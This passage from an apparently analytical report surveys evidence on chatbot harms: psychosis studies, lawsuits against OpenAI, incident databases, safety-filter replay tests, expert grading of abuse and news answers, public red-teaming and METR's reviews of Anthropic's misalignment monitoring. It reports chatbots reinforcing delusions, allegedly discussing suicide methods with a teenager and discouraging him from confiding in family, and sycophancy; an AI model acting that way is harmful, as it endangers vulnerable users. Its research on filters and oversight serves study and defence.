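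*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The researchers found 73 people with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

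The ordinary users provide a comparison group, which Moore and colleagues' study of donated chat logs lacked. Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but doctors may also ask new patients more about possible triggers, which could produce the same difference. The researchers thought a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

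The paper is less convincing about how common the problem is. The 28 cases are 0.013 per cent of the patients, and Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of how many weekly users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of hospital patients over more than three years differs from a share of users in one week or a share of messages, so any match is a coincidence. The records may also miss many cases. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, one psychologist at the same hospital reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, a quarter of the number the search found in the whole hospital.

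### What lawsuits bring out

A lawsuit can sometimes show what a company knew about its product, which hospital notes cannot. The plaintiff's complaint, the document that opens the case, may quote private chats that a family has kept. If the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, discovery lets each side demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath. State attorneys general can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. A persona tester cannot get a company's internal emails or the logs of a particular person who was harmed.

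In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents relied on conversations they found on his phone after his death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The child-safety groups' tests had shown that ChatGPT could say such things to an invented teenager, but the Raines' complaint concerns conversations with a real one.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court filing, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got round its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A count of such messages cannot settle the dispute, because a chatbot can both warn and encourage the same person, as Pierre and colleagues' transcripts show.

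Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while OpenAI falsely assures users that it is safe. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. State prosecutors had already reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Attorney General says they then opened a criminal investigation.

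These are allegations, not findings, and the lawyers who write a complaint choose the passages that help their client. Some of the evidence is also not new, and repeating it in a complaint does not make it stronger. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida cites an international study involving the BBC and NPR to argue that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's reliability. In that study, about 45 per cent of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news.

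In a private lawsuit over the same shooting, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, which the plaintiff, a victim's widow, says cannot protect it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A judge who accepted one of these arguments could dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT had contributed to the shooting. Neither a dismissal on such grounds nor a settlement would establish whether the allegations were true.

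More lawsuits do not necessarily mean more evidence. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. Like coordinated user reports, the eight complaints should not count as independent evidence. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its partners filed four private lawsuits the same day, having already filed about a dozen. Each private case at least concerns a different person, with different chats. Sometimes the plaintiff's history makes it hard to establish cause, a problem psychiatrists also face. For example, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

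Companies' internal records could add much more, such as whether staff had noticed a harm and what they did about it. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, minors, older people and internal policies, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). The public may never see these records, though, because courts can keep confidential documents sealed and companies can settle before a trial.

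### How incident databases are made

Incident databases collect reported AI failures, mostly from news coverage. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group all coverage of one event under a single incident. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), the database held 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports, or about five per incident.

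AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has people review its entries. It defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers its material automatically and defines incidents more broadly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded the monitor from their research for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* for those two reasons.

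An AI model writes the OECD monitor's summaries and decides whether each event is an "incident", in which harm has occurred, or only a "hazard". It can make mistakes, as in the monitor's entry on the Danish hospital study, which is titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026). The model classed the event as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides, although Olsen and colleagues had written that their notes were not evidence of cause. The summary mentions the study's 54,000 patients but not that only 38 of them showed signs of possible harm. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view.

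The number of entries in a database is a poor measure of harm, partly because entries differ so much in size. One OECD entry covers about 3 million Grok images, while another might cover a single death. The number also depends on how much attention AI is getting:

entries = harmful events × share that reach the database / average number of events per entry.

Suppose 10,000 harmful events happen every year and a database records 1 per cent of them, with one entry per event. If journalists become more interested in AI and the share rises to 3 per cent, new entries will rise from 100 to 300 a year with no change in harm. Laws that require developers to report incidents could have a similar effect. New entries could also fall while the harm continued, if editors decided that readers had seen enough stories about chatbot delusions.

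Li and colleagues point out that a database of single events tends to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of work for human artists.

### Replaying old failures through safety filters

Incident records can still show whether existing safeguards are aimed at the right problems. In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at the company Giskard AI reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations with enough of the text to replay. They wrote a harmless version of each by changing the chatbot's replies, then ran both sets through ten filters designed to catch unsafe content. They also tried three general-purpose models as filters. The table gives some of the results.

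| Filter | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Harmless conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught more harmful conversations than any of the other nine purpose-built filters, but it also flagged 35 of the 68 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 51 per cent as the term is usually defined. The paper gives the rate as 40 per cent, which is the share of LLM Guard's flags that were wrong (35 of 87).

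The filters missed so much partly because many of them look for abusive or dangerous language, while the most common problem, found in more than a third of the incidents, was misinformation. For example, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. The wording alone would not trigger a filter that had no information about her. Some filters also processed each message separately, without the rest of the conversation.

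The general-purpose models did much better, but they had the advantage of a list of ten kinds of failure drawn from the same incidents, while most of the other filters used their own categories. Some of the incidents were also famous enough that they may have appeared in the models' training data. All these systems date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how current filters perform.

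RealHarm also defines harm by its effect on the company running the chatbot. Damage to the company's reputation was the main harm in almost 90 per cent of the incidents. The collection is therefore useful to businesses that want to avoid embarrassment, but it probably leaves out private conversations that hurt only the user.

### Harms that the lists leave out

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers recorded what went wrong in each case, what harm resulted and who was harmed. In 301 cases, the problem was at least partly how someone used the system, and 198 of the 499 involved malicious use, such as fraud with a deepfake. Only 56 involved a model stating something false as fact. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system.

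These results suggest that testing a model's answers to its own users would miss many of the harms that reach the news. Li and colleagues also found a kind of harm they had not seen in earlier lists. AI-generated material was overwhelming places meant for human work, and several magazines had closed their online submissions after receiving large numbers of poor machine-written stories. A tester could have read one of those stories and seen no harm in it, because the harm came from how many there were.

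The news coverage also has gaps. The 499 incidents include 108 of impersonation or identity theft but only five of emotional distress and one of self-harm. Reporters can easily miss a conversation about suicide because it usually stays private, unlike a deepfake of a politician, which is made to be seen. The totals also include some harms that may not have happened, because the researchers assumed the worst when a report didn't give the outcome. They counted one case as a serious harm because a chatbot had convinced someone to have their dog put down, though they didn't know whether the advice was wrong.

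Rao and colleagues compared what developers and researchers worry about with what the AI Incident Database records. They took developers' worries from about 460,000 model cards, which describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and researchers' worries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which listed 967 risks. They used a language model to help sort all three sources into the same seven categories. The table shows four of them.

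| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and technical limitations together made up about four-fifths of the risks developers mentioned, compared with about half of the recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, this applies much more to developers, because the researchers' figure of 17 per cent is not far below the 22 per cent among incidents.

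Even the developers' figure needs some caution. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, mostly because developers had left the standard template unfilled. Much of the rest was copied text, which Rao and colleagues counted each time it appeared. The 4 per cent may therefore reflect what developers paste into a form more than what they foresee. Most of these cards also describe models for other people to build on, so their developers may not know what the final product will be.

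A mismatch between the researchers' list and the incident database does not show which is wrong. Social and economic harms made up 18 per cent of the list but only 4 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the researchers' foresight, since such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if the researchers had exaggerated these harms. For almost two years, hardly any published cases supported Østergaard's warning about delusions, and anyone who had judged it by the incident databases in 2024 would probably have dismissed it.

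## Investigations led by affected communities and local experts

Østergaard could warn about chatbot delusions long before incident databases contained many cases, because he knew what psychosis looks like. A stronger claim is that only people with the relevant language, job or experience can recognise certain harms at all.

The claim that affected communities and local experts find harms others miss can mean two things. They may notice more, like the users in everyday audits who find faults that a product team missed. Or they may see the same answer as everyone else but judge differently whether it does any harm.

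If local experts simply notice more than other testers, a developer can ask them what to look for and turn their answers into a list for those testers. A list is much less useful when people disagree about what counts as harm, because they may still disagree when they all know the facts.

### Chatbot advice for survivors of abuse

People whose partners use technology to spy on them or harass them may ask a chatbot for help, and bad advice can put them in danger. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) tested four chatbots on such questions. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are designed for people in abusive relationships, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

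The team, at New York University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, collected 1,183 questions from Reddit, Quora and published research on abuse. They kept those that asked for technical help with abuse by a partner, then chose 193 to cover 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out, such as spyware and shared phone plans. An abuser might have written 54 of these, so the main results cover the other 139. Two researchers graded 268 answers, made up of GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions and a sample of 43 from each of the other chatbots. They checked the answers against trusted sources, about three per question. Two members of the team work directly with survivors, though no one on the team has experienced abuse by a partner.

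The graders found fault with 86 per cent of the answers. Depending on the chatbot, 44 to 62 per cent were not fully accurate and 54 to 74 per cent were unsafe. Ruth and Aimee did no better than the general-purpose models.

Much of the bad advice would look sensible to someone who had never worked with survivors. Nineteen answers suggested securing the home Wi-Fi, which helps little if the abuser lives in the home or has already put spyware on the phone. Others recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but does nothing about spyware. When a partner knows too much about what happens on someone's phone, support clinics treat it as a sign of possible spyware, but the chatbots missed this clue.

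"Unsafe" mostly meant that an answer lacked a warning. For example, 80 answers did not mention that an abuser who loses access to a phone or account may become more dangerous. Not every unsafe answer would therefore lead to someone getting hurt, but a survivor who didn't already know about this risk could not have learned of it from those 80.

To check their consistency, the two graders first marked the same 30 answers. They agreed well on completeness (kappa 0.75) and safety (0.73). They agreed perfectly on accuracy, but only because they rated all 30 answers fully accurate. The graders later found some inaccuracy in at least 44 per cent of each chatbot's answers, so either the sample was unusual or they became stricter. The check therefore doesn't show how well they agree about inaccurate answers. They reviewed each other's later ratings, which should have caught some mistakes.

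The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate five answers each on how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Participants felt at least somewhat confident about 72 per cent of Ruth's answers and more than 87 per cent of Claude's and Aimee's. Aimee got the best average ratings on both questions, although the experts had found it the least safe of the four.

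Survivors gave no higher ratings to the answers that experts considered faultless than to the rest, but only 22 answers were in that group, too few to reveal a modest difference. Experts and survivors were also answering different questions, and someone can feel confident about following dangerous advice. Survivors' ratings therefore can't replace a technical check, but the experts could not have supplied what survivors said about their own lives. One participant, whose spouse paid the bills, feared that getting a separate phone plan would start an argument. Others said they could not afford what the chatbot suggested, or found its answer too long to take in (one of Ruth's answers ran to 692 words).

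The study partly supports both versions of the claim. The experts noticed missing warnings, and Prakash and colleagues compiled the experts' notes into a list of 45 recurring errors that a developer could use as a checklist. But a developer can't use a checklist to determine in advance whether a survivor can act on a piece of advice, because that depends on money, housing and the partner's temper.

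All four chatbots have probably changed since the test. The researchers also told GPT-4o and Claude to put the user's safety first, so a survivor who typed a question without that instruction might have got a worse answer. They allowed only one reply per question, and a longer conversation might have led to a better answer.

### News answers graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used local experts on a much larger scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Florida cites this study in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and were not meant to trick the assistants.

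The assistants answered between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. The table breaks this down. Its last column uses the study's raw counts and leaves out misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
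| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45 per cent would fall to about 34 per cent. Gemini's main fault was in sourcing, such as giving no links or citing a page that doesn't support the claim, and it had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy. So the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that got the news wrong. The figure most relevant to Florida's case is ChatGPT's 36 per cent.

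Catching some of the mistakes required local knowledge. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. A Radio France journalist recognised the segment as comedy, which a grader in another country could easily have missed. A journalist at the Italian broadcaster Rai noticed that Copilot's account of efforts to raise a sunken yacht left out a diver's death almost a month earlier.

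Other complaints depended on what the journalists considered harmful. In an answer based largely on content from the Dutch broadcaster NOS, ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change". NOS objected that the word "positive" expressed an opinion that readers might attribute to NOS. Many readers would see nothing wrong with the word, but public broadcasters have more reason to care because they depend on a reputation for impartiality.

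They also have a commercial interest. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and it worries that assistants are drawing readers away. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the graders from favouring one company over another, but the graders could still be hard on all of them. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their reporting where possible, and many lifted technical blocks that normally keep assistants out. Ordinary users seldom ask for this, and the request may have caused some of the sourcing errors.

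The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Each set contained only about 120 answers, so chance could easily move a result nine percentage points either way, but it couldn't easily produce a gap this wide. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter. Because each broadcaster graded its own set, these explanations can't be separated, and the EBU warns against using the study to compare countries. Three of the broadcasters worked in French and three in German. If those sharing a language had also graded some of each other's answers, the results would have shown how much the scores depended on the grader.

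In a similar BBC study published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers had significant problems. The BBC's share fell to 37 per cent in the new round. That fall is too large to be chance, but improvements in the assistants may not explain all of it. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which are especially hard for assistants.

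The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The following month, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a different test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. This test doesn't show whether the 45 per cent has fallen, because a chatbot can be good at rejecting known falsehoods and still cite the wrong page for an ordinary story.

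### The Human Line Project

In both of these studies, researchers or employers recruited the experts. The Human Line Project, which supplied some of the chat logs for the Stanford study of delusions, grew out of one family's experience. In March 2025, a relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in his twenties from Quebec, announced that he had developed a ChatGPT-based AI that was sentient and capable of love. According to The Logic, the relative then cut off everyone in the family except Brisson and was hospitalized after weeks of talking to the chatbot.

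Brisson contacted policymakers, lawyers and academics, who knew of the problem but had little research to rely on. He began gathering evidence himself by collecting stories from Reddit, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. He founded the Human Line Project that same month, about nine months before a peer-reviewed journal published what was probably the first clinical case report.

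People send in their accounts through an online form or find the group through Reddit. Futurism reported more than 50 submissions when the group's support chat had just over two dozen active members. Michigan Public (2026) reported about 200 members by January 2026. AFP's *I applied to be pope* gives 300, most of whom had used ChatGPT.

As with the incident databases, this growth may reflect publicity. Friends and relatives can join too, so one case may bring in several members. ChatGPT's large share may also reflect its popularity.

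The group has revealed a pattern, because its members could compare stories from people who had never met. A family dealing with only one person's delusion might reasonably blame that person's circumstances. The worst stories involved involuntary hospitalisation, broken marriages, disappearances and deaths.

A form can only record what someone says happened. To check an account, an investigator needs the chat logs, and also medical records if the account includes a diagnosis. The Stanford team could read the logs it received, so there is independent evidence of what the chatbot wrote in those cases. The Logic also reported that the group was in the early stages of a research project with Zeynep Tüfekçi at Princeton.

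Keeping the group closed makes members' stories harder for outsiders to check, but it probably also brings in people who would otherwise stay silent, because it protects them from strangers' reactions. Members told Futurism that when they described their delusions in public, strangers blamed them or assumed they had already been ill.

### Rotterdam's welfare algorithm

A welfare claimant whom an algorithm has selected for a fraud check may not know that an algorithm was involved, and has no record like the conversations that chatbot users can save.

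Rotterdam used a system first developed by the consultancy Accenture to score the fraud risk of each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The system used 315 pieces of information about each person. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the system could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the system and an account of their methods.

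Claimants told the reporters what it was like to be investigated, which nobody could have learned from the code. But no claimant could see anyone else's score, so claimants alone could not have proved that the system treated some groups differently. The reporters used freedom-of-information requests and eventually obtained both the trained model and its training data. Data specialists then ran the model, changing one characteristic of a person at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a score.

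This was a code audit, the method Sandvig and colleagues thought outsiders could rarely use. It worked because a public body owned the system and had to answer requests for documents. An outsider can't make the same request of a private chatbot company.

The result is strong evidence of how the model treated different people, but it doesn't show how many it wrongly flagged. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated. Nobody knows how much fraud there was among the rest, so nobody can say how well the scores matched it.

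### Whom developers consult

The people in these cases had to organise or find a journalist, partly because developers seldom ask for their views. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Most answered about one system, past or present.

In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents said they had involved typical users. Only 11 per cent had involved people who are affected by the system but don't use it, although 32 per cent said their system affected such people. For the general public, the figures were 4 and 28 per cent. So at most about a third of the respondents whose systems affected non-users had involved them, and at most about one in seven of those whose systems affected the general public had involved the public.

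Kallina and colleagues found that developers who knew their system affected non-users did not consult them significantly more often than other developers did. With only about 40 respondents in the first group, however, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

Most consultation served to make a product more useful or easier to sell. It also tended to come late, in tests of a prototype or interface, after the system's purpose was fixed. One of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed had warned management about serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said management cared only once there was bad press that might "affect our numbers".

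These percentages are limited evidence about the large AI companies, because about three-quarters of respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they worked in many roles and industries. The interviewees also seemed unusually keen on consultation. If the survey respondents were too, the true figures for the industry could be lower still.

### Red teaming with the public

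Some organisations try to involve outsiders through public red-teaming events, then analyse the results so that the developer can fix the faults and test later models for them. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied this practice in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, using 26 interviews and observations of three events.

The events widen the range of testers. According to Singh and colleagues, they can also educate the public, because participants learn how the models fail and how to use them with those failures in mind.

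Singh and colleagues' main criticism is that the public can test only systems that companies have already built. Participants can report a bad answer but have no say in what the system is for or whether anyone should build it. The usual prompting exercise also leaves out the organisation behind the model and the conditions in which people will use it. Military and cybersecurity red teams often examine these wider causes of failure. Singh and colleagues would start from people's everyday experiences of harm and use them early in development.

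Whether a red-teaming event comes too late depends on what it is supposed to change. For example, Prakash and colleagues found that the chatbots Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that an abuser might have asked. Members of the public could find that fault in an afternoon, and the developer could still try to fix it. But a red-teaming event gives survivors no way to say that a helpline should spend its money on human advisers and not recommend a chatbot at all.

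### Who does the work, and who is missing

Community investigations depend on people who have often been hurt by the systems they investigate. Some of the Human Line Project's moderators have had delusions themselves, and they now spend time with people who are still having them. Drivers who helped with FairFare risked trouble with the company that paid them.

Academic researchers can pay participants and limit their exposure to harm, but those limits also restrict what a study can find. Prakash and colleagues paid participants $3.50 for the main survey, or $14 an hour. They used questions that were already public and did not ask survivors to talk to a chatbot about their own situation, for fear of traumatising them again. That was surely right, but the study therefore can't show how the chatbots handle a long conversation with someone in danger.

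Members of a community also disagree with each other. When several survivors rated the same answer, their agreement was poor, below 0.4 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. This may reflect their different circumstances rather than carelessness. For example, someone whose partner checks every receipt may be unable to follow advice to buy a second phone, even if a person with their own income could do so easily.

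Expertise is also scarce in many places. Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology-enabled abuse, in New York, Seattle and Madison. The EBU study included broadcasters from Europe (including Georgia), Canada and the United States, but none from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia.

Those gaps may well hide worse performance. Assistants were more likely to link to a source when they answered in English than in other languages. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when the question asked for GPB's own reporting. Journalists were at least checking the answers in Georgian, so they could notice this. The average set of answers took about a dozen journalists, who graded ten each, so a newsroom in Lagos or Lima could do the same.

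## What outsiders are allowed to see, and how they report what they find

A newsroom that grades a chatbot's answers needs only an account from the company. It can then measure how often the answers are wrong, but not how many people read them or what happened next. Companies hold most of the records that could show this, and they also write the rules for outsiders who test their products.

### Five levels of access

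Outsiders may work from a system's public outputs, its interface, its API, records that users hand over or, rarely, the company's own logs. The table compares how well each source can show whether a harm exists, how common it is and whether the system caused it, and how soon anyone could find out.

| Access | Does the harm exist? | How common is it? | Did the system cause it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
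| Public outputs | Yes, if publishing the output is itself the harm | Yes, but only for public use | Yes for the output, seldom for later effects | Days |
| Interface | Shows flaws, not injuries | Gives a failure rate for the chosen prompts | Can show what changes the system's behaviour | Days to months |
| API | Shows flaws that the product may not share | Gives a failure rate for many more prompts | As for the interface, with more control | Hours to days |
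| User records | Yes, with evidence of what happened to the person | No, unless donors resemble other users | Shows the order of events, seldom the cause | Usually after the harm |
| Company logs | Partly, because they end when the chat does | Yes, for anything a detector can recognise | Yes, if the company runs an experiment | Possibly hours |

Public data is sometimes more useful than privileged access. Outsiders could count Grok's images more reliably from its public posts than they could have from donated chats, because they didn't need users to volunteer the posts.

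The API is the quickest way to send thousands of prompts, but its answers may differ from the product's. Wang and colleagues found that changing the API's settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably reproduce the website's answers. Testing the website itself is slow. The team sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot detection. At that pace, one account would need about six days without a break to ask one system their 1,458 questions five times each. The full versions of the six general benchmarks would take about four months.

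Only the company can randomly assign its real users to different versions of a product, as OpenAI did before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. Such an experiment could also show whether a change makes people mention suicide more often.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A few outside evaluators now get much deeper access by agreement with a developer. One is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Even a careful reader with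 only the public version could have overestimated the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, and did neither. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) later announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, explaining that some of the company's safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

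Private data also affected METR's next review. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which was a much broader right than it had announced in October.

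The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

These reviews covered AI's role in Anthropic's research and dangerous misbehaviour by its models, not harm to ordinary users, but a similar arrangement could help there too. A reviewer inside OpenAI could read a random sample of the conversations its psychosis detector had flagged, plus some it had not, and publish the detector's error rates. The public would have to trust the reviewer, but the error rates would not reveal anyone's conversations or much that a competitor could use.

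### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Most outsiders have no such agreement, and the terms of service may forbid what they want to do. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point to bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which a company could read broadly enough to cover ordinary research. Persona testers also give false names and ages. A company that objects can close their accounts, which does the most damage to studies that depend on accounts with weeks of history. In the tests of ChatGPT for Teens, for example, only accounts with that much history triggered an alert to parents.

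Breaking a website's terms is less likely to be a crime in the United States than researchers once feared. Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and several other researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law in court. In 2020 a judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate that law. But a company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract, and defending the lawsuit costs money even if the researcher wins.

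X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023. It accused the group of scraping posts in breach of its terms and of using another organisation's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X said that CCDH had chosen posts selectively to drive away advertisers, and that this had cost X tens of millions of dollars. CCDH said X was trying to silence a critic.

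In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading CCDH's reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The ruling, which X appealed, did not give researchers a general right to scrape X.

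### The attempt to deport Imran Ahmed

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, is British and a permanent resident of the United States. In late 2025, the US government imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans, accusing them of working to censor free speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Ahmed sued to stop the government from detaining and deporting him, and a judge temporarily blocked it from detaining him.

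On 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's case. She thought he "very well may have valid causes of action", but under a recent appeal ruling she had no jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She left his protection from detention in place for five business days so that he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it.

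In CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026), Ahmed says the government is punishing him for research and advocacy that the US constitution protects. He cites the group's count of Grok images as an example of its work. The government says it is the one defending free speech. Preska noted that the Secretary of State had made this claim "without a hint of irony".

Other foreign researchers had been more successful in July, when Judge James Boasberg blocked the wider policy of denying visas to, or deporting, foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech on social media. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research had challenged the policy, and Boasberg ruled that it likely violated free speech, according to Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*. He found that researchers could reasonably believe the policy put their immigration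 status at risk "simply because they work in content moderation". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had defended visa bans as a response to foreign officials who censor Americans.

Neither ruling decided whether the government may deport Ahmed over CCDH's work. Preska did not reach that question, and Boasberg was considering a general policy. CCDH has kept publishing despite the threat, releasing *Safety Not Found* in November. But a graduate student on a visa has no legal team and could choose a safer subject, and nobody can count the studies that researchers avoid for this reason.

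### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Researchers who do find something often have nowhere useful to send it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three remedies, largely borrowed from software security:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for how researchers should behave
- disclosure programmes at AI companies, with a legal safe harbour for people who follow those rules
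- a shared centre that passes each report to every company it concerns

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. In the version Longpre and Appel describe, the promise holds unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules.

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot has told someone who missed a dose of a blood thinner to double the next one, which could cause dangerous bleeding. She reads the company's rules for researchers, opens a test account and asks about a missed dose in 50 new chats. She gets the dangerous advice in 12 of them, a failure rate of 24 per cent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 37 per cent.

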